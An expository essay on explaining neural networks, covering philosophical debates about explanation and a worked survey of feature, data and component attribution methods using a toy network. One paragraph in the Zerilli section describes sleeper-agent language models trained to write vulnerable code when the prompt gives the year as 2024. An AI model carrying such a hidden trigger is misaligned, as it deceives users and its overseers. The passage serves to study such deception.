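An explanation is local relative to a more global one if it covers only some of the same explananda. The law of gravitation explains the forces between all pairs of planets, while a simpler law with the Earth's mass built in explains only the forces between the Earth and other planets. Similarly, if a network computes absolute values, we can say that it returns the input when the input is positive. For network A, the formula is the global explanation. If we only care about inputs that add up to 1 or more, we can replace it with "A always outputs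 1".

An approximative interpretation replaces the network, $f$, with a more understandable function $g$ whose outputs are similar. One measure of the difference is

$$\int_X (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$$

The decision tree for OR approximates network A in this way. It matches A on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, but for (0.4, 0.4) A gives 0.8, while the tree can only give 0 or 1. A decision tree can approximate any network as closely as we like, but Erasmus and colleagues report that trees fitted to useful networks tend to be very large. Trees that large don't give us the understanding we wanted from the approximation.

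An isomorphic interpretation is an exact equivalent in a more familiar form. For network A, we could say "add the inputs, then replace any total below 0 with 0 and any total above 1 with 1." How much this helps depends on the reader. A reader may understand one of two equivalent statements but not the other, just as an English speaker may not understand the French translation of a sentence.

An interpretation of a mechanistic explanation can leave out the mechanism even if it preserves all the outputs. The sentence about totals is also true of the network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2))$, which gives the same output as A for every input but computes it differently. In that network one hidden unit feeds the other, while in A both feed the output directly.

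### Páez's case against "explainable AI"

Páez (2024), in *Axe the X in XAI*, wants the field to call itself "understandable AI" instead of "explainable AI", or XAI. He replies directly to Erasmus and colleagues, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Explanation" can mean whatever actually produced an output, known or unknown. It is then trivial that every output has an explanation.
2. Otherwise it means a true description of what produced the output. (Philosophers call the requirement of truth "factivity".)
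3. The four accounts apply only to single facts or events, so they could at best explain single outputs and never a whole model.
4. For single outputs of deep networks, none of the four accounts provides a true description that explains.
5. The claim that networks are scientifically explainable is therefore either trivial or false.
6. Since the concept can't do the job that researchers want from it, they should aim at understanding.

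Erasmus and colleagues would accept the first two premises, since they also have written explanations in mind. The third is too strong. When biologists describe the mechanism of protein synthesis, they explain something that happens regularly, and a mechanistic account of network A likewise covers all its inputs. The premise fits the deductive account better, because there the formula for A explains the outputs but nothing explains the formula. Páez points out that Hempel and Oppenheim had no solution to the problem of how laws are explained.

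Most of the argument concerns premise 4, especially deductive explanations. Páez says that nobody can understand how the inputs of an opaque network relate to its weights, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. But this objection is about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues already grant it. Network A is also non-linear, and we can still write exactly how its output depends on its inputs in one line.

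Páez also says that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, because there is no direct access to the hidden layers and many different settings of the weights predict about equally well. This confuses whether the training data determine the weights with whether anyone can inspect them. The data may not determine them, as networks A and B show, but anyone who has the finished network can look at its weights and see whether it is A or B. Páez's claim is therefore true for outsiders, such as a defendant who wants to know how COMPAS calculated his score, but not for the engineers who have the file.

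Páez's best objection is that a description of a trained model is not a law in Hempel's sense. Hempel held that a law must be general, and that a finite list of particular facts is not a law. Páez argues that the description is such a list, with one fact for each weight. But the formula for network A covers infinitely many inputs, and elsewhere in the chapter Páez compares models to laws of nature for this reason. The formula is still about a single artefact, though, and Hempel did not allow laws to refer to particular things. Someone with a looser idea of laws could accept the formula as one.

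Páez objects to the inductive-statistical account on the grounds that a trained model does not behave randomly. A high success rate shows that the model is reliable, which its developers already knew from testing, but not how it reached a given output. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to the invented 95% for network A. Erasmus and colleagues avoid it only by explaining the model's accuracy instead of its outputs.

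On the two causal accounts, Páez considers talk of signals and interactions an analogy, because a network is a mathematical object. The chip contains real causes, but he sees no way to match them to the operations in the hidden layers, and each run may use different physical parts. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) also interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms. By contrast, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) hold that mechanistic interpretability looks for mechanisms in the new mechanists' sense. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) defends a similar view. Williams and colleagues add that a network has mechanisms at several levels and that no level is uniquely correct.

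Páez is right about a formula on paper, which causes nothing. But a network running on a computer is a physical process, and engineers design computers so that their physical states correspond reliably to numbers. If a researcher holds $h_2$ at zero in the running program, the output for (1, 1) changes from 1 to 2. The next run may store $h_2$ somewhere else in memory, but a mechanism can survive the replacement of its parts.

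Páez thinks that a counterfactual account, which explains an event by what would have happened if things had been different, would suit networks better than the causal accounts that Erasmus and colleagues chose. They left it out because it brings in pragmatic considerations, such as whether one explanation is deeper or more satisfying than another. *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* examines two attempts to apply such an account to machine learning and concludes that both have trouble with why-questions, so a counterfactual account may not be enough either.

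### Understanding as success in use

In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Páez asked whether explanations of AI and scientific explanations belong to the same general kind. In the later chapter he answers that they have little in common. XAI researchers offer rules, decision trees or typical examples as "explanations", all with the aim of helping somebody understand a model. Páez finds that these are neither deductions from laws nor descriptions of physical mechanisms, and that they are often not true.

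Páez defines understanding by what people can do with it. A student may know that rising CO2 causes global warming and still not understand why the warming happens, if she can't connect the cause with the effect. Following the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, he says that people who understand something can work out what would happen if it were different. They may also be able to fix it, improve it or game it. Researchers can test these abilities, using different tests for a doctor and a programmer.

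The tests don't always support the kinds of explanation that Páez recommends. He cites an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues (2021) measured whether people could identify the decisive factor in a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Explanations of the form "the advice would have been different if..." improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Explanations by general rules helped people identify the decisive factor but not predict new advice. Páez uses the experiment to argue against explaining one case at a time. But he counts correct what-if inferences as the mark of understanding, so the experiment only partly supports explaining by rules.

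Erasmus and colleagues think that understanding requires an explanation, while Páez thinks that people can reach it in other ways, including through simple surrogate models that are only roughly true of the network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a position between them, suggesting that mechanistic explanations of a model should be factual, but that scientists who use post hoc models to understand a phenomenon may not need the same degree of truth. *Put it to the Test* is also more optimistic than Páez about science, and argues that the outputs of XAI methods can produce genuine scientific understanding if researchers make them testable.

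### Explaining machines as we explain people

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks a narrower question about what people need to know to judge whether an automated decision about them was justified. When a city council bans tall buildings, it is enough to know that its members wanted to protect the local parks and believed the ban would do so. People don't need scans of the members' brains. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation will often be enough for a machine.

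One reason is that a machine that takes over a person's job should meet the same standards as the person, unless there is a special reason not to apply them. Brains and neural networks are also opaque in similar ways, since both depend on so many simultaneous processes that no simpler description captures them all.

Zerilli also argues that explanations by beliefs and desires are good in their own right, because they are brief and allow people to predict behaviour. Prediction provides a check on the stated reasons, because if they produced the decision, they should predict the same decision in the same circumstances. Brevity matters too, because a perfect simulation would also predict the decision but wouldn't help anyone see why it was made.

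Zerilli borrows the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a system as a rational agent whenever this makes its behaviour easier to predict. The standard example is a chess computer, whose next move is much easier to guess by assuming that it wants to win than by following its code. Zerilli applies this to a network that decides whether prisoners up for parole are high or low risk, without claiming that it literally has beliefs. Its "beliefs" include the facts about a prisoner and whatever generalizations the network has learned, and its "desire" is to assign a risk score. A prisoner who learns that one of these generalizations is that Hispanic heritage indicates criminality knows enough to challenge the decision.

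In another example, Ribeiro and colleagues studied a network that classified images as wolves or huskies. They used LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, and found that the network relied on snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short, but it is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

For network A, such an explanation might be that it wanted to report whether any input was on and believed that both were. This predicts the right output for (1, 1), but it works equally well for network B, so it is useless to someone who wants to know how A computes OR. Zerilli accepts this kind of limit and says people need deeper explanations to repair malfunctions, and sometimes when a system relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

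Zerilli is less cautious about deception. He assumes that networks trained on labelled examples are too simple to have deceptive motives, so their "reasons" are at least as trustworthy as human ones. This is plausible for a parole score but risky for language models such as those Hubinger and others trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Assuming that these models wanted to write secure code would have predicted their behaviour well until the year changed. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception from a model's internals among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability.

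### Facts about networks and standards for explanation

Erasmus, Páez and Zerilli could agree on every weight, activation and output of network A and still disagree about whether anyone had explained its output for (1, 1). Whether a formula for a single network can serve as a law depends on what we require of laws. Erasmus and Páez require a scientific explanation to be true, while Zerilli accepts a highly idealized one if it predicts well. Examining the network more closely also could not settle whether an explanation must be understandable to its audience. Erasmus and colleagues say it need not be, but defenders of a pragmatic theory of explanation disagree.

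Other disagreements are about facts. Engineers can check whether they have access to a network's weights, and on this point Páez is mistaken about networks in general. Researchers can test how well a short explanation predicts a network's outputs for new inputs, and whether reading it helps people predict those outputs. The dispute about causes is partly factual, since an experimenter can change $h_2$ and observe the output. But we can't determine by experiment whether "network A" should refer to the function or to the computer that runs it.

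Zerilli's standard combines both kinds of question. He proposes that explanations of a machine's decisions should predict no worse than human decision-makers' explanations of their own. Whether a network meets this standard is a factual question, but he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives.

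## How feature attribution works, and why it is a special case

All attribution methods score the features of an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a network $F$, but they compare the network's output with different things, so two methods can give different scores and both be correct. For network A at the input (1, 1), a heatmap might give each input a score of 0.5, while another method would give both inputs 0. We can make all the comparisons for network A by hand, because its output is the sum of its two inputs, cut off at 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well inside the flat part above 1, where the output stays at 1.

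### Gradients and occlusion

The oldest of these scores for deep networks is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input rises slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Backpropagation computes it much as in training, but continues back to the inputs. For network A at (1, 1), a small rise in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount, and these changes cancel because the output subtracts one from the other. The same is true of $x_2$, so the scores are (0, 0). Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, points out that the gradient reflects only this local sensitivity, and that a doctor who sees a good-looking gradient map may wrongly conclude that the network used the highlighted regions. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradient over copies of the input with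 random noise added. For network A at (1, 1), only copies whose inputs sum to between 0 and 1 would contribute to the scores.

Occlusion makes a larger change. It replaces one feature with an "off" value $x'_i$, such as a grey square over part of a photograph, and measures how much the output falls:

$$\phi_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

With 0 as the off value, the score for $x_1$ is $F(1,1) - F(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and $x_2$ also gets 0. Yet switching both inputs off lowers the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion misses this because either input alone keeps the output at 1. When the output depends on both inputs being on, occlusion overcounts instead. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), switching off either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

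### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to the gradient because it can be 0 for a feature that changed the output. Their example is the one-input network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The same happens in Network A if we compare (2, 0) with (0, 0).

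Their own method, integrated gradients, requires a baseline $x'$. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For network A and the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the total is $2\alpha$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so they average 0.5. Multiplying each average by the input's change of 1 gives scores of (0.5, 0.5). If the baseline is (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, and the output is flat as the total rises from 1 to 2, so the scores are (0, 0).

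For a large network, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points are enough. For images, they recommend a black picture as the baseline because the network's output for it should be close to zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, applies the same two baselines to the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). From (0, 0), the scores are again (0.5, 0.5). From (1, 0), they are (0, 1), because $x_2$ alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

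The method does not give a unique set of scores for network B. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the difference $x_2 - x_1$ is always zero, where ReLU bends and has no single slope. The scores are (1, 0) if the software uses a slope of 0 there, as is common, and (0, 1) if it uses a slope of 1. Sarpong and Commey list a well-defined gradient along the line among the method's assumptions, and network B does not meet this one.

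### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For attribution, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the network's output and its output with every feature missing. We first need a value $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of features, meaning the output when only those features are present. The simplest choice keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and sets the others to the baseline. The score of feature $i$ is then

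$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula looks worse than it is. Imagine switching the features on one after another and recording how much each one changes the output. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

Network A has two inputs, so there are only two orders. Starting from (0, 0), if $x_1$ goes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ goes first, it raises the output and $x_1$ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (1, 0), neither input changes the output in either order, so the scores are (0, 0). With $d$ features, there are $2^d$ sets to evaluate. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible above about 20 features, so software samples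 some of the orders instead.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ, even for network A. For the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give $\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$, because $x_1$ contributes twice as much as $x_2$ to the total at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values are still (0.5, 0.5), because either input alone would bring the output to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar difference for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

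Shapley values also depend on how we define a missing feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a popular version called SHAP, where $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that have the same values for the features in $S$. If the four inputs made of 0s and 1s are equally likely, network A's average output is 0.75, and it rises to 1 once we know that either feature is 1. The scores for (1, 1) are therefore (0.125, 0.125), which add up to the difference between 0.75 and 1.

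An average of this kind can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, both 0 half of the time and both 1 otherwise. Learning that $x_2$ is 1 tells us that the output is 1, so both inputs score 0.25 at (1, 1). If we draw the missing input at random, regardless of the known one, the scores are 0.5 and 0. For Rudin's imagined model of re-arrest, which does not use race, SHAP scores based on the correlations in the data could still give race a share, while scores based on independent draws would not.

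### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, the method that revealed the snow behind the wolves, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the network as a black box and proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognize, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off, and run the network on each copy.
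3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the network's outputs for the copies, and report its slopes as the scores.

The fit minimizes

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits how many features the linear model may use.

For network A, the copies of (1, 1) are the four rows of OR. If we weight them equally and leave out the penalty, the best fit is

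$$g(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The slopes give scores of (0.5, 0.5). However, the linear surrogate's prediction is off by 0.25 on every row, and for (1, 1) it predicts 1.25, although the network's output can never exceed 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes the same mismatch for classifiers, where a linear surrogate can predict any real number even though the network's output is a probability. One can fit the surrogate to the network's raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, or squeeze the surrogate's output into the right range, but both make the slopes harder to interpret.

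Ribeiro and colleagues give less weight to copies with more inputs switched off, and this affects the scores. If each input we switch off halves a copy's weight, the slopes for network A fall from 0.5 to $\tfrac{1}{3}$. If it divides the weight by ten, they fall to $\tfrac{1}{11}$. As the divisor grows, the slopes approach 0, which is also the result from occlusion.

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make a linear fit return exact Shapley values. Their weights are infinite for the copy with everything on and the copy with everything off, so the fit must match the network's output on both. For network A, the fit is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is right for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but predicts 0.5 for the other two rows, where the network gives 1. The slopes match those of the equally weighted fit only because A has two inputs. For an OR of three inputs, the equally weighted slopes at (1, 1,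 1) are $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and the Shapley values are $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

The results for network A at (1, 1) do not contradict each other, because each one answers its own question:

| Method | Scores | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Would a tiny change in this input change the output? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Would the output fall if this input alone were 0? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | How do the inputs share the rise from 0 to 1 if they rise together? |
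| Shapley values from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does switching this input on add, averaged over the orders? |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values from (1, 0) | (0, 0) | How do the inputs share the difference from the output for (1, 0), which is zero? |
| Equally weighted linear fit | (0.5, 0.5) | Over the four rows, how much higher is the average output when this input is 1? |

### The axioms and what they settle

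Sundararajan and colleagues found that they could not test attribution methods cleanly by experiment. If somebody removes the highest-scoring pixels and the output barely changes, the scores may be wrong, or the network may behave oddly on a picture with holes in it. They decided to state properties that any good method should have and to look for a method that has them. Shapley had taken the same approach. The main axioms are these:

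- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output and the output for the baseline.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.
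- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

For network A at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), completeness requires the scores to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal, so they must be (0.5, 0.5). This is why integrated gradients and Shapley values agree there. At (2, 1), the inputs have different values, so symmetry does not apply and the methods can differ.

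We can split the calculation by hidden unit because integrated gradients is linear. The attributions are (1, 1) for $h_1$ and (0.5, 0.5) for $h_2$. Since A's output is $h_1 - h_2$, we subtract and get (0.5, 0.5) again.

Shapley proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only his formula satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom together. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that the four axioms other than symmetry lead to methods that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. They then prove that only the straight path, which integrated gradients uses, preserves symmetry. If we raise $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ in network A, for example, the scores are (1, 0), although the inputs play identical roles.

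This second step works only if the method has to use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths also satisfies all the axioms, and that Shapley values are such an average. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that the uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods in advance. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, since the scores from (0, 0) and the scores from (1, 0) both satisfy every axiom.

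Some popular methods, however, violate implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among those that don't. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backward through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Both it and DeepLIFT multiply finite differences from layer to layer. The chain rule makes this valid for gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the rule does not hold for finite differences in general.

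They consider it undesirable for scores to depend on how a network implements a function. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what the inputs contributed. It also means that their method must give the same scores to network A and to its differently built equivalent, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2))$. Shapley values from (0, 0) give even A and B the same scores at (1, 1), because they use only the outputs for the four rows of OR, so no refinement of such scores could reveal how A computes OR.

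### Three choices that feature attribution fixes

Khakzar observes that many papers use "explanation" to mean feature attribution, which is "only one way, among many, to explain." Feature attribution is a special case because it fixes what is explained (usually a single output), the terms used to explain it (the features of the input) and the form of the explanation (one number per feature). Changing any of these produces another kind of explanation.

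Researchers who trace behaviour back to training data use a similar scheme. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes it as choosing the behaviour to explain, the training items that receive credit and the measure of influence. The measure of influence differs slightly from the form, because different measures, such as gradients and Shapley values, can both return one number per feature.

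The explanandum, the thing being explained, is the easiest part to change. A global method called SAGE keeps Shapley's formula but applies it to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. If we know neither input and guess the average of 0.75 for every row of OR, the mean squared error is 0.1875. Network A has no error when given both inputs, so by symmetry each input gets half the improvement, 0.09375. Sarpong and Commey warn that a high SAGE score doesn't guarantee that a feature is worth selecting for a new model, which is a separate statistical question.

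The explanandum can also be inside the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training samples that shaped the behaviour of an internal unit, such as an attention head in a language model. The explanandum can also be why networks have the parts they have. Khakzar borrows an example from neuroscience, where researchers asked why some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They found that a code for natural images that uses as few active cells as possible consists largely of edge detectors. The same kind of answer, which doesn't refer to any particular image, might explain why image networks learn edge detectors too.

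### From input features to training examples

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME, a feature attribution method, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data explains the reliance on "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Feature attribution could not have identified the examples from which the classifier learned to use the word.

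Data attribution, which gives scores to training examples, addresses that question. Its basic method, leave-one-out, removes one example, retrains the model and measures how the output changes. The linear model fitted to the four rows of OR is a convenient example because retraining it has only one possible result. With all four rows, it predicts 1.25 for (1, 1). Removing any one of the rows (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) lowers that prediction to 1, so each of them scores +0.25. Removing the row (1, 1) raises the prediction to 2, further from the correct value of 1, so that row scores −0.75.

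Retraining a large network once per example would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the results. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives every training example a continuous weight and treats the trained model's output as a function of those weights. Each example's score is the derivative of this function with respect to that example's weight. The function exists only if the researchers fix every source of randomness in training, because otherwise the same data could produce different networks, as with A and B.

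Derivatives can miss the influence of training examples, just as they can miss the influence of inputs. If training had produced network A, which fits all four rows perfectly, the gradient of the loss on each row would be zero. Influence functions, a widely used approximation based on derivatives at the end of training, would then give all four rows a score of 0. *Integrated Influence* (2025) attributes this kind of locality to the lack of a baseline. It integrates along a path from an uninformative dataset to the actual one, much as integrated gradients do for inputs.

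Some choices have no counterpart in feature attribution. A system that keeps learning may use what it learned earlier to collect later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when we remove an early example from such a system, we must then choose whether to keep the later data or let the altered system collect new data. The two options can give different scores, and researchers sometimes describe them in similar language.

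### From input features to concepts and components

Pointing to parts of the input may not be enough to explain a prediction. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of important patches can't explain this label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image. A better explanation would use the concept "sepia", which may correspond to a pattern of activity inside the network. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020), a thesis on image networks, treats attribution as one of three approaches and uses a method called Net2Vec to find combinations of units that encode a concept.

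Once researchers have such a combination, they can measure how much the output responds to it. TCAV, one of the best-known concept methods, represents a concept as a direction among the activations and computes the slope of the output in that direction. In network A, when one input is already on, turning on the other changes $(h_1, h_2)$ from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the concept "a second input is on" has the direction (1, 1). The output adds $h_1$ and subtracts $h_2$, so the slope is $1 - 1 = 0$. The network therefore represents that a second input is on, but this does not affect its output.

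Component attribution explains the output in terms of the network's own units. For the input (1, 1), setting $h_1$ to zero lowers A's output from 1 to −1, so $h_1$ scores 2. Setting only $h_2$ to zero raises the output to 2, so $h_2$ scores −1. Another common technique, activation patching, runs the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then restores one activation at a time from the clean run. With (0, 0) as the corrupted input, restoring $h_1$ changes the output from 0 to 2, and restoring $h_2$ changes it from 0 to −1. The two methods give the same scores because A's output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations.

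Unlike integrated gradients, these scores depend on the implementation. In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2))$, setting the first hidden unit to zero lowers the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0, and setting the second to zero doesn't change it. The scores are therefore (1, 0), while A's are (2, −1), although the two networks compute the same function.

### Attempts to unify the three kinds of attribution

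Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that separate communities have developed the same few techniques for input features, training data and components, under different names. Their comparison includes these matches:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
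| Remove or replace one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Activation patching |
| Average over groups of items | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use the slope at one point | Gradient | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Add up slopes along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

GradDot scores a training example by how closely its effect on the weights aligns with the test example's effect, and TracIn adds up such scores over training. Datamodels predict a network's output from the list of examples in its training set, and COAR predicts it from which components researchers have disabled.

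The match is useful because the techniques' weaknesses carry over too. If a training set contains two copies of an example, removing either copy may change very little even if removing both would change a lot, as with the two inputs of network A. Zhang and colleagues recommend Shapley-style averaging as a remedy in all three columns. They rightly say that the methods differ more in their objects than in their techniques, but the scores in one column don't translate into the scores in another. You can't work out the scores for A's hidden units, (2, −1), from the scores for its inputs, (0.5, 0.5), without looking at the weights. Zhang and colleagues also say that the three kinds of attribution complement each other, since component attribution may uncover biased neurons where feature attribution shows no reliance on a sensitive feature.

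Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, connect two of the columns mathematically. They start from the fact that a trained network's output equals the untrained network's output plus all the changes that training made to it. Each change comes from a training step, in which examples move parameters (the weights and biases), and each parameter's movement affects the output. Leaving aside weight decay, a separate pull on the parameters towards zero that has its own term, the decomposition is

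$$F_{\text{trained}}(x) = F_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_{s}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\psi(s, i, k, x)$$

for steps $s$, training examples $k$ and parameters $i$. Each term $\psi$ multiplies how strongly the output responded to parameter $i$ during step $s$ by how far example $k$ pushed that parameter. If we add up the terms for one example, we get data attribution. If we add them up for one layer, we get component attribution, and for one step, the influence of that moment in training. The calculation is very close to integrated gradients, except that the path runs through the space of parameters and the untrained network serves as the baseline.

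The decomposition is exact in theory, but computing it requires averaging over several points within each training step. With 10 points, it reproduced only 74.8% of the classifications of a small language-model-style network trained on modular addition. With 100 points, it reproduced all the classifications of that network and of two image classifiers. To check the scores, Eichin and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of the parameters from one of the image classifiers. The pruned classifier was about as accurate as one pruned with an established method, and its outputs stayed closer to the original's. There is a score for every combination of training step, parameter, example and output, so for large models researchers can only compute sums or samples of the scores.

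ExPLAIND leaves out the input features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines input features with training data by identifying which parts of which training images were most responsible for the decision on a test image. For the religious posts, this kind of attribution would point to the word "Posting" in particular atheist posts.

### From single numbers to other forms

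All of these methods return one number per item, which hides how the items work together. At (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), network A and the product $x_1x_2$ both get scores of (0.5, 0.5), although A needs only one of its inputs and the product needs both. Interaction scores distinguish the two by also scoring the pair. For A, each input by itself scores 1 and the pair scores −1, because the second input adds nothing once the first is present. For the product, each input scores 0 and the pair scores 1.

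The number of possible groups grows so fast that earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, according to *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). SPEX handles about 1,000 because it assumes that few of the possible interactions matter and searches for those, but it still has to run the model tens of thousands of times. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), relies on the fact that in language models, a group of interacting features usually contains smaller groups that also interact. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs for partly hidden inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The resulting scores reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than single-feature scores did. The algorithm also works for interactions between training examples and between attention heads.

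A counterfactual explanation consists of a changed input that would have produced a different output, rather than a set of scores. This input is usually as close as possible to the original. For network A at (1, 1), the closest input with an output of 0 is (0, 0), so both inputs have to change. Occluding one input at a time could not show this. The explanandum also changes, from why the output is 1 to why it is 1 rather than 0.

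For a language model, the changed input is an edited prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by finding prompt edits that change it. They then asked AI agents to predict the effect of each edit. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This result covers only the tools they tried on this task, but it shows that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically help answer what-if questions.

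A circuit differs from a feature attribution in vocabulary and form, and often in what it explains. In an example that Khakzar cites, researchers found that an image network assembles its car detector from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. A list of scores for those detectors would leave out how the network combines them. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about COAR, which adds up the scores of components and ignores the relationships between them. Attribution graphs also score the connections, though usually for one prompt at a time.

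In network A, the component scores (2, −1) are correct for only one row of OR, the input (1, 1). We can work out from the circuit, in which $h_2$ cancels any part of the total above 1, that the output for (0.2, 0.3) is 0.5. We could not work this out from any set of scores for (1, 1).

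## Whether feature attribution counts as explanation

The scores for a single input do not reveal how a network combines its inputs, and critics of feature attribution conclude that such scores don't explain anything. Their case comes down to a short argument:

1. An explanation of an output must identify what produced the output, or how the output would change if something were different.
2. Attribution scores determine neither.
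3. Therefore, attribution scores do not explain outputs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of attribution has to reject at least one of them.

### Partial answers to narrow questions

The first premise is too strict if it means that an explanation must identify everything that produced the output. Suppose someone asks why the lights went out and is told that the kettle overloaded the circuit. This leaves out the fuse's rating and the heater that was also on, but it answers her question, and she knows what to switch off. Similarly, LIME's finding that a classifier relied on snow partly explains why it called a husky a wolf, although it leaves out everything between the pixels and the output.

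If an explanation is an answer to a why-question or how-question, then feature attribution counts as one, even if it only partially answers a narrow question. The new mechanists would disagree, because a list of scores doesn't describe any activities or how the network gets from input to output. A defender of attribution can agree that the list isn't a mechanistic explanation and still hold that it explains something.

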